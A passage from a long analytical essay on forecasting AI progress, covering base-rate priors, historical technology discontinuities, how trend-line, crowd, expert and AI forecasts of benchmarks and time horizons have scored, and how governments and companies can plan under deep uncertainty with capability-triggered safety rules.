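Davidson thinks this is far too high. Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year, so someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, that rises to 99%. The rule leaves out the common knowledge that ambitious research takes a long time.

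His solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial, which we can write as 1/*N*. After *n* failures, her estimate for the next trial is

E(*p*) = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

The higher the number *v*, the more strongly a forecaster holds her initial view and the more slowly failures lower her estimate. Davidson usually sets *v* to 1, in which case an initial estimate of 1/300 falls to 1/364 after 64 failures.

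When *v* is 1, the chance of success within the next *x* years is *x*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *x*). This is Gott's formula with *N* − 1 years added to the age, as if researchers had already failed for that long before 1956. If *N* is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose *N*.

| Reference class | First-trial probability |
|---|---|
| Feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) |
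| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considers the first class the most relevant, but his evidence for it was a list of 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list left out failures, so he had to allow for them. He considers the conjectures the least relevant, though they have the best data. For technologies that transformed society, he assumed only two past cases.

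From these he chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. He then changed what counted as a trial. Counting each 1% increase in total research effort raised his central estimate from about 4% to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computation behind the largest AI model raised it to 15%, because computation was growing fast enough to fit many trials into the period. After weighting the different versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

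A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, called the method useless, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability of success in one. Davidson's partial answer is that it makes little difference whether a trial is a month or a year if the forecaster sets the chance of success over a long period, such as 10% in the first 20 years. But the forecaster still has to choose the 10%. Davidson calls all four of his arguments fairly weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

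By design, the method also ignores how close AGI seems. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the years since 2020 count as six more failures. Counting each year as one trial, the central estimate for 2036 then falls to 10/379, or 2.6%, mainly because fewer years remain. Almost everything in METR's record happened in those six years, but none of it affects the estimate. Davidson intended his numbers as a starting point for forecasters to combine with other evidence.

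His approach does make the starting date less important. Under Laplace's rule, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

The same adjustment works for the age of the AI trend. Suppose the forecaster believes, before she looks at AI, that half of all fast technological trends keep their pace for at least five years. She can then add five years to the age in Gott's formula. The chance that the trend ends within two years falls from 20%, 48% and 64% for the three starting dates to 14%, 22% and 25%. The starting date now matters less, but she needs a record of other technologies to justify the five years.

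### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose that a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A machine that now reaches 800 units has delivered 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early. The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years as substantial and those of more than 100 years as large. They also judged subjectively whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend.

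Twenty of the 38 trends (53%) had at least one substantial jump, and twelve (32%) had a large one that clearly departed from the past trend. Ten events produced these large jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years.

These frequencies are upper limits at best, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They started from about ninety suggested cases, many of them from questions they had posted online (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. For comparison, its author assumes that a stricter check would confirm a third of them, which would leave 8%.

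The size of a jump also depends on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the hyperbola implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Instead, it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

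### Can these technologies stand for AI?

AI Impacts' measure hardly registers jumps in a trend as fast as AI's, because it counts a jump as substantial only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, more than METR has recorded since 2019. A single new model could raise the horizon from one hour to a full working year and still not count as substantial, since that is only about six and a half years of progress.

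So it is not very reassuring that the two AI trends in the sample had no substantial jumps. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend based on two years of competition results. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 result four years ahead of trend stands out on the chart. Grace cautions that two trends aren't very many.

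For AI forecasts, it is more useful to know how often growth rates change. Grace found relatively sharp changes in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. It jumped in 1987 with a new kind of material and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If this pattern holds for AI, a model that lands far above the trend is a reason to expect faster growth afterwards. That would favour the steeper-slope reading of Claude Mythos Preview over the one-jump reading.

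Grace describes this link as a quick observation that someone should check. Part of it may be automatic, because when growth speeds up between two data points, the next point lies above the old line and looks like a jump. Some jumps also were not followed by further progress. For example, after the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

Other jumps were predictable from a different record. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year, but their speed couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, the record speed rose about fourfold. A forecaster could have seen the jump coming by following the range of aeroplanes, but not from the crossing times alone, which showed steady progress by ocean liners. Grace thinks the same was true of intercontinental missiles.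 AI could produce similar jumps on tasks that require several skills at once, where success stays at zero until the weakest skill is good enough.

Unlike in AI Impacts' sample, breaks in the cost trends of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies were so small or rare that older data still improved the forecasts. But Farmer and Lafond's records mostly cover a few decades, while AI Impacts searched for dramatic change and its trends often cover centuries. A forecaster who groups AI with Farmer and Lafond's technologies should keep most of the old data, and one who groups it with AI Impacts' trends should expect a sharp change at some point. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the forecaster has to use judgement to choose among them.

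Grace gives no yearly rate for changes in growth, so the forecaster has to guess how long a technological trend usually keeps its pace. She can at least work out how much her guess affects the forecast. If trends typically last two years, an AI trend that began with reasoning models has a 32% chance of changing pace within the next two years. If they typically last twenty years, the chance is 8%.

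## Which forecasts of AI progress have turned out best?

We can compare forecasting methods fairly only when forecasters answered the same question at about the same time and the answer is now known. Few forecasts of AI progress meet these conditions. The best case comes from around the start of 2025, when a crowd of 421 volunteers and a research team using a trend line both predicted AI scores on three benchmarks about a year later.

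### A trend line against a crowd

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. They drew a straight line through the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and extended it to that date. They then converted the predicted rating into a score on each benchmark with an S-curve fitted to past results. They had backtested six methods on 38 older models, with typical errors between 8 and 20 percentage points. This method had the second-lowest error, 9.5 points, and they chose it because almost every frontier model has a Chatbot Arena rating.

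Most of the volunteers came to the survey through X or the newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they expected faster progress than most.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Trend line | Crowd's median | Result, end of 2025 |
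|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with and 1 is that of a human expert.)

The trend line and the crowd both overshot on SWE-bench Verified by six or seven points and undershot on Cybench by 16 to 20, with the trend line slightly closer on both. On RE-Bench the crowd was almost exactly right, while the trend line predicted only about a quarter of the gain.

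The crowd had an advantage there. Many of its members answered after OpenAI had announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. Most of the models used for the trend line predated reasoning training, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too low for that reason. Their RE-Bench data also came from agents that METR had put little effort into tuning. They expected a RE-Bench score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That score was reached about a year earlier than they expected. The date fell inside the interval, but this is only weak evidence that the forecast was good, because the interval was almost eight years wide.

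On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the crowd expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, it expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. The FrontierMath forecast was this close partly by luck, because people who answered before o3 had a median about 30% below the final value and those who answered afterwards had one about 10% above it. Epoch AI's reviewer also forecast too high. In May 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score clearly above 50%, and he now thinks he read too much into o3's jump from 2% to about 25%.

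### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew 4.8-fold, so even from the correct starting figure they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion.

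By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. One such event doesn't make 30% a bad forecast, but the reasons people gave were wrong. Many argued that models couldn't invent new threats and overlooked that they might help beginners with known ones.

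Epoch AI suspects that forecasters did better on benchmarks because they had better data to extrapolate. The uncertainty ranges fit this explanation. Some respondents gave 80% intervals, which should contain the result 80% of the time. Between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue.

### Trends that fell behind

Trend lines usually fail when the pace of progress changes, and Ho and colleagues measured the size of the error in one such case. They fitted the trend in their capability index to data up to September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and compared it with the following year's results. The trend slightly underestimated progress. They chose about the worst cutoff date available, since every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model.

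So even at a bad moment, a trend line gave a usable forecast for one year, but its error would have kept growing. In the same data, the best score rose by 0.35 units a year before spring 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. A forecaster who kept the old slope would therefore fall another 0.34 units behind each year, which is about half a year of progress at the new rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete on its own, and its trend went out of date much faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 8 months as estimated in November 2025 and 4.7 months as estimated in February 2026. The first estimate implies that task lengths grow 2.8-fold in a year and the second 5.9-fold, so the one-year forecast roughly doubled in three months. The next two models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's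 GPT-5.5, still landed well above both trends.

AISI doesn't know whether those two models mark a new trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's warning that the evidence doesn't show how the rate of progress will change or when AI will reach specific thresholds. Anyone who used the doubling times to predict dates went beyond what AISI claimed.

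A forecaster could instead switch to a faster trend at the first sign of one. Ho and colleagues tested an automatic alarm for this on simulated data. When the pace of progress doubled, the alarm usually went off within two or three months. It also went off in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. On the real index it measured a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under its threshold of 2, so it would not have gone off when reasoning models arrived.

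### Two forecasters who changed their minds

People can use evidence that a trend line leaves out, such as what they see when they work with a new model. Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt both follow AI closely, publish numerical forecasts and later check them. Their records show how hard it is to judge in time whether progress is speeding up.

Cotra placed third out of 421 people in the survey for 2025. She scored her own forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

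On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would have by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year-end, but she chose a median of 24 because progress might have sped up, with a 60% range from 15 to 40 hours. The next month METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be more than 100 hours.

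She knew the 12-hour estimate was noisy, and she relied more on the results for individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would double three times between February and the end of December. That gives about 96 hours starting from 12 hours, or about 43 hours starting from 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest recalculated value for Opus 4.6. Even the lower result is just above her January range, so her revision looks right, although METR may never be able to measure the horizon well enough to check.

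Her January method was also reasonable. She adjusted the long-run trend slightly towards the recent one, much as statisticians recommend for short series. If she had extended METR's trend since 2024 (a doubling every 109 days on the original tasks) from Opus 4.5, she would have forecast about 60 hours. Caution about recent data reduces the average error over many forecasts, but it increases the error when the speed-up is real.

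Greenblatt had made the opposite forecast at the start of 2025, when he thought that the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, and he forecast doubling times of about 170 days for the next two years.

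That forecast proved too low within six months. Starting from GPT-5, a doubling time of 170 days gives a time horizon of 4.8 hours for February 2026, or 7.4 hours after adjusting for METR's enlarged task suite. METR's estimate was 12 hours. Greenblatt wrote in 2026 that several models in a row had beaten his expectations.

| When he gave it | Chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 |
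|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 25% |
| August 2025 | about 15% |
| Spring 2026 | just under 30% |

After two large revisions, his forecast was close to where it had started. Each revision was a sensible response to the latest models, but someone who had ignored the news for fifteen months would have held nearly the same view. Other forecasters moved in the same way. The 2026 post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows them shifting towards later dates in 2025 and back towards earlier ones in 2026. These forecasts of a distant event moved with the last few releases, which suggests that people gave those releases too much weight at least once.

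### How AI 2027 has scored

AI 2027 is unusual among scenarios because it includes many checkable predictions. It was also close to a real forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimated the pace of progress for each measurable prediction, with 100% meaning that reality had kept up with the scenario, and found an overall pace of about 65%.

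That percentage was averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%.

The scenario's worst forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model reached 74.5%. It slightly underestimated revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. This was much closer than the crowd's revenue forecast, although it came several months later and covered only one company.

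The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. The forecast therefore looks much too fast on the published graph, even though it looks accurate when the model is rerun.

The authors then used the 65% figure to estimate when the scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would happen. Slowing the whole scenario by that factor put this stage between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

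This method assumes that the average pace so far will continue. Later in 2026, the same group calculated that AI's contribution to research, one of the items that had been behind the scenario, was five months ahead of it. It had lagged in the early grading mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the beginning of 2025. Both grades rest on rough estimates of a quantity that nobody measures well.

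Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, covers a longer period. Published in 2021, it described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right and lists some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, about three years earlier than he had predicted. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected didn't happen.

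The result is impressive because five years is a long time in this field. But the judge, Scott Alexander, is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on AI 2027, and people remember the 2021 scenario because it did well. Testing whether detailed scenarios work as a method would require collecting and scoring others from 2021.

Another prominent forecast will soon be testable. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt later explained his scepticism in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. In November, public models completely failed to design useful evaluations for METR, which counts against Anthropic's date, though Anthropic's internal models may be better.

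### Panels of experts and superforecasters

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks from Hypermind, a forecasting platform, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 52% in several years, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. A Google model reached 50.3% within about a year.

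Progress beat the forecasts on three of the four benchmarks, all except the one measuring how well image recognition withstands deliberate interference. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that performance was at the far high end of the forecasters' distributions, and that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for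 the public.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two medians, with almost eight months to go. Naam's later copy of METR's chart shows about four hours for the same model, above all three medians.

The panel also forecast when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Together with the answers for 2026, these dates imply quite different rates of progress over different periods.

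| | Implied doubling time, April to December 2026 | Implied doubling time, from then to eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 months | almost 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 7 months | about 15 months |

(Assuming that each group's date means the middle of the year.)

Both groups followed METR's long-run trend for the rest of 2026 and expected progress to slow sharply after that. Together, the experts' two answers require progress to become about five times slower almost at once. Some panellists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, and medians from separate questions aren't always consistent. But many people seem to extend a trend when they think about the next few months and choose a comfortably distant year when asked for a date.

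There is little evidence on whether experts forecast AI progress better than superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claims that AI experts, including many people worried about AI safety, have been better at predicting AI's course, but its author belongs to that group and gives no scores. In the 2026 panel, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, and so far their forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work.

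People's long-term expectations also made little difference to the accuracy of their short-term forecasts. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

### Can AI systems forecast AI progress?

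AI systems have become good forecasters in general. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested them on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Lu used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The best models appeared to beat the average of Metaculus users but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

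*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus of about 80 papers and its own contests, similarly found that AI forecasters were better than the public, competitive with active human forecasters and worse than the best ones. In a recent season of the Metaculus Cup, a contest with about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI system took third. In a test described on Astral Codex Ten, a commercial system read 212 sources and answered a question in five minutes for $8.

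Most questions in these contests are about elections, conflicts and markets, where a diligent reader can find many similar past cases, but AI progress has few. An AI forecaster has the same fifteen or thirty frontier models to learn from as everyone else, and reading faster doesn't add observations. It might still help by finding results that people have overlooked or updating hundreds of small forecasts every week. The results so far don't show that AI systems would have noticed the speed-up of early 2026 sooner than Cotra did.

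A backtest that asks a current model to forecast 2025 from what people knew at the end of 2024 can be unreliable because the model's training data may already include the results. Companies train models on text up to a certain date, called the training cut-off. If the cut-off is in early 2026, the training data probably includes the final 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified. The model's forecast of 81% would then be recalled from that data rather than worked out from the earlier evidence.

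Telling the model to ignore later information doesn't solve this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably identify which parts of their knowledge come from after a given date. Its method splits a model's reasoning into separate claims, checks when each became known, and bases the forecast only on those known by that date.

A model with an earlier training cut-off cannot remember the outcomes, but information about them can still leak into the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes leaks through the choice of questions and through date-limited web searches. A researcher who writes questions in 2026 about benchmarks that mattered in 2025 is likely to pick ones on which something notable happened, so a model can score well by always predicting large gains. A model that searches only for pages from before 2025 may still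 find pages updated later, and the order of the results may reflect what people now consider important.

An AI system may also copy human forecasts that it finds online. It can then match the crowd in a test without being able to forecast on its own, and on new questions it will fail where the crowd fails.

Testing trend lines on old data has a milder version of the same problem, because the tester already knows about reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts for January 2026 eleven months before anyone knew the results, so those forecasts are better evidence than their backtest. The clean way to test an AI forecaster is also to record its predictions now and wait for the results.

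### Why the winners may only have been lucky

The forecasts above did best on benchmark scores about a year ahead, where a simple trend line and the median of a well-informed crowd were usually within 20 percentage points of the result. Forecasts of time horizons went out of date within weeks or months in 2026. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, but time horizons have no upper limit, so a forecaster who gets the growth rate wrong can miss by a far larger factor. Revenue forecasts were off by a factor of two after one year. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can't yet be checked against an outcome, so we can see only how forecasters have revised them.

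These results give little basis for ranking the methods, because most of the outcomes share a cause. If developers discover a better way to train models, scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench all rise, and every cautious forecaster is wrong on all three. Five benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones. For the same reason, it is hard to judge whether the crowd's intervals were the right width. Well over a hundred people gave an interval for each benchmark, but those intervals can be checked against only five related results.

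When the outcomes being forecast share a cause, rankings also reward bold guesses. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025. She can guess who will win the presidential election and make every other forecast fit that guess. Half the time she will score very well, so she is much more likely to rank first than an honest forecaster.

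Suppose ten questions will all resolve yes if AI progress is fast and no if it is slow, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). One who answers 90% to everything gets 0.01 if progress is fast and 0.81 if it is slow, for an average of 0.41. The second forecaster is worse on average, but she has an even chance of beating the first on all ten questions. After a fast year like 2026, many of the forecasters at the top of the table will be people who always expect fast years.

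Luck matters even in contests with varied questions. Only two people and two AI systems from the Metaculus Cup's top ten in spring 2026 were in the top ten again partway through the summer. The company whose AI system came third in the spring had another system in 40th place at that point in the summer.

If one method gives the better forecast 70% of the time, it takes about fifty independent questions to show this with reasonable confidence. A yearly survey of five benchmarks whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with each other would take about thirty years to provide as much evidence.

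## How can decisions be made without a reliable date?

Showing which method forecasts AI best could take thirty years, and governments and companies can't put off their decisions that long. Researchers call this situation deep uncertainty, meaning that the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, which model describes the problem or what probabilities to put into it. Ordinary uncertainty is easier to handle. Insurers, for example, don't know which houses will burn down next year, but they roughly agree on how many will. AI forecasters have no such agreement. Moss's four growth curves fit METR's data about equally well, but on three of them AI can do a month's work by late 2028, and on the fourth it almost never can.

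### Scenarios instead of dates

Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They use scenario analysis, describing a few possible futures in detail and working out a response to each. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, recommend the same approach to AGI forecasts in their April 2026 review of the field's methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific dates as weak ones, because no AGI forecast has yet reached its predicted date. Planners should therefore prepare for futures that are plausible, serious and not yet covered by existing plans.

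Sarma and colleagues also argue that it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That is hard to accept, since a security programme that takes three years to build would be ready by 2030 but too late for 2027. They concede that on the shortest timelines, many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready in time.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), deliberately makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: if they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress through 2030 will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically,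 without choosing between these paths. The chair and lead writers had started to publish updates between editions because a yearly assessment was too slow, as they explained in October 2025 in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

### Finding a plan that rarely does badly

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a more formal method called robust decision making. The planner starts with the available plans, tests each one against many possible futures and looks for one that does acceptably well in nearly all of them. Planners usually predict the future first and then pick the best plan for it.

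Suppose a government is considering security measures for AI companies. The measures cost 100 and would prevent a loss of 300 if AI became dangerous. The government could put all the measures in place now, wait for clear evidence, or spend 20 on preparations now and the other 80 once AI reaches a chosen level of capability.

| Total cost if AI becomes dangerous | in 2027 | in 2030 | after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
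| Build everything now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait for clear evidence | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Prepare now, finish later | 160 | 110 | 20 |

(Invented numbers. The last plan includes some damage before the measures are complete. The last column counts only spending before 2040.)

We can compare the plans by regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the cheapest plan for the same future. Building everything now has a regret of 100 if the danger comes after 2040, and waiting has a regret of 200 if the danger comes in 2027. The two-stage plan is never the cheapest, but its regret is never more than 60.

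The planner then looks for conditions that would make her preferred plan fail. Here the weak point is the signal to finish the work. If the government notices the danger late and suffers damage of 200 in 2027 instead of 60, the two-stage plan costs 300, as much as doing nothing. The result also depends on which futures she includes, since building everything now has no regret if she leaves out the last column.

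Sarma and colleagues think a government should pay for technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems whatever timeline it expects, because both are useful in every scenario. They think strict safety rules in the near term make sense only if dangerous AI is close. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear, they argue, but the government has to set up the insurance and retraining schemes years earlier.

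### When is a better forecast worth waiting for?

A precaution that costs *c* and prevents a loss *L* is worth buying when the probability of the loss is greater than *c*/*L*. Suppose three models estimate this probability at 5%, 30% and 60%.

| Cost of the precaution | Loss it prevents | *c*/*L* | 5% model | 30% model | 60% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 300 | 1/50 | Act | Act | Act |
| 100 | 300 | 1/3 | Don't act | Don't act | Act |

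The decision about the cheap precaution is the same whichever model is right, so a better forecast within the models' range would not change it.

The forecast matters a great deal for the expensive precaution. If the decision-maker gives the models equal weight, her overall probability is about 32%, just under the threshold, so she doesn't act and her expected cost is 95. If she could learn which model was right before choosing, she would act only under the 60% model, and her expected cost would be the average of 15, 90 and 100, or about 68. Learning which model was right would save her about 27 on average, more than a quarter of the price of the precaution.

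But the loss may occur while she waits. If a quarter of the risk falls in the waiting period, the saving drops from 27 to about 12. Waiting to buy the cheap precaution would clearly be a mistake, because it costs only 6 and the delay would add about 24 in expected losses.

People also disagree about *c* and *L*. Sarma and colleagues point out that the costs of premature regulation are easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the innovations that companies never pursued. They also warn that a large enough catastrophe can seem to justify almost any spending. If *L* is 30,000 instead of 300, even the expensive precaution passes the test at a probability of one in 300. A government with a limited budget therefore can't fund every precaution that passes, and has to compare how much expected loss each one prevents per dollar. That requires an estimate of how well each precaution works. If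 a precaution works only a third of the time, its threshold triples. The cheap one would then need a probability of 6%, so the 5% model would no longer justify it.

### Rules that depend on capability

A government or company can avoid naming a date by promising to act when AI reaches a certain capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such frameworks often contain such promises. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink any assumption of long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

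According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Anthropic's threshold for AI's effect on its own research is a speedup large enough to produce two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches that threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

The company has had trouble telling whether it has reached such a point. By February 2026, its models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. AI tools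 have improved greatly since then, but the trial still shows how wrong such impressions can be.

In August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that the company was noticeably less sure this time because its best tests had saturated. Brinsa reports that the company thought its private estimate of the speed-up, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. METR, however, thought that describing the speed-up as "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", and Chan and Huamani quote its view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

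METR published its review on 5 November and found it plausible that the models as of 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold. The review came almost four months after that date, slightly longer than METR's latest doubling time for time horizons. Anthropic had finished training two newer models in the meantime. So even though METR had generous access, its review came too late to trigger any action on the models it covered.

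METR's finding also shows why a rule needs to specify how much certainty is required before acting. If Anthropic acts only when it has probably crossed the threshold, it does nothing when the estimate is just under two. But if the extra security costs little compared with the loss it might prevent, a modest chance that the company has crossed the threshold is enough to justify it, for the same reason that the cheap precaution was worth taking under all three models. By that standard, Anthropic already had reason to act when crossing the threshold was considered "plausible".

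A company can allow for the delay by setting its trigger early. Suppose it wants stronger security in place before its AI has a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), and that measuring the horizon and installing the security take eight months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow almost fivefold in that time, so the company has to start when the horizon reaches about 36 hours. If they double every seven months, it can start at about 76 hours. The rule still requires a forecast, but only over eight months instead of many years. It also requires a test that can measure horizons at the trigger level, and METR's January suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

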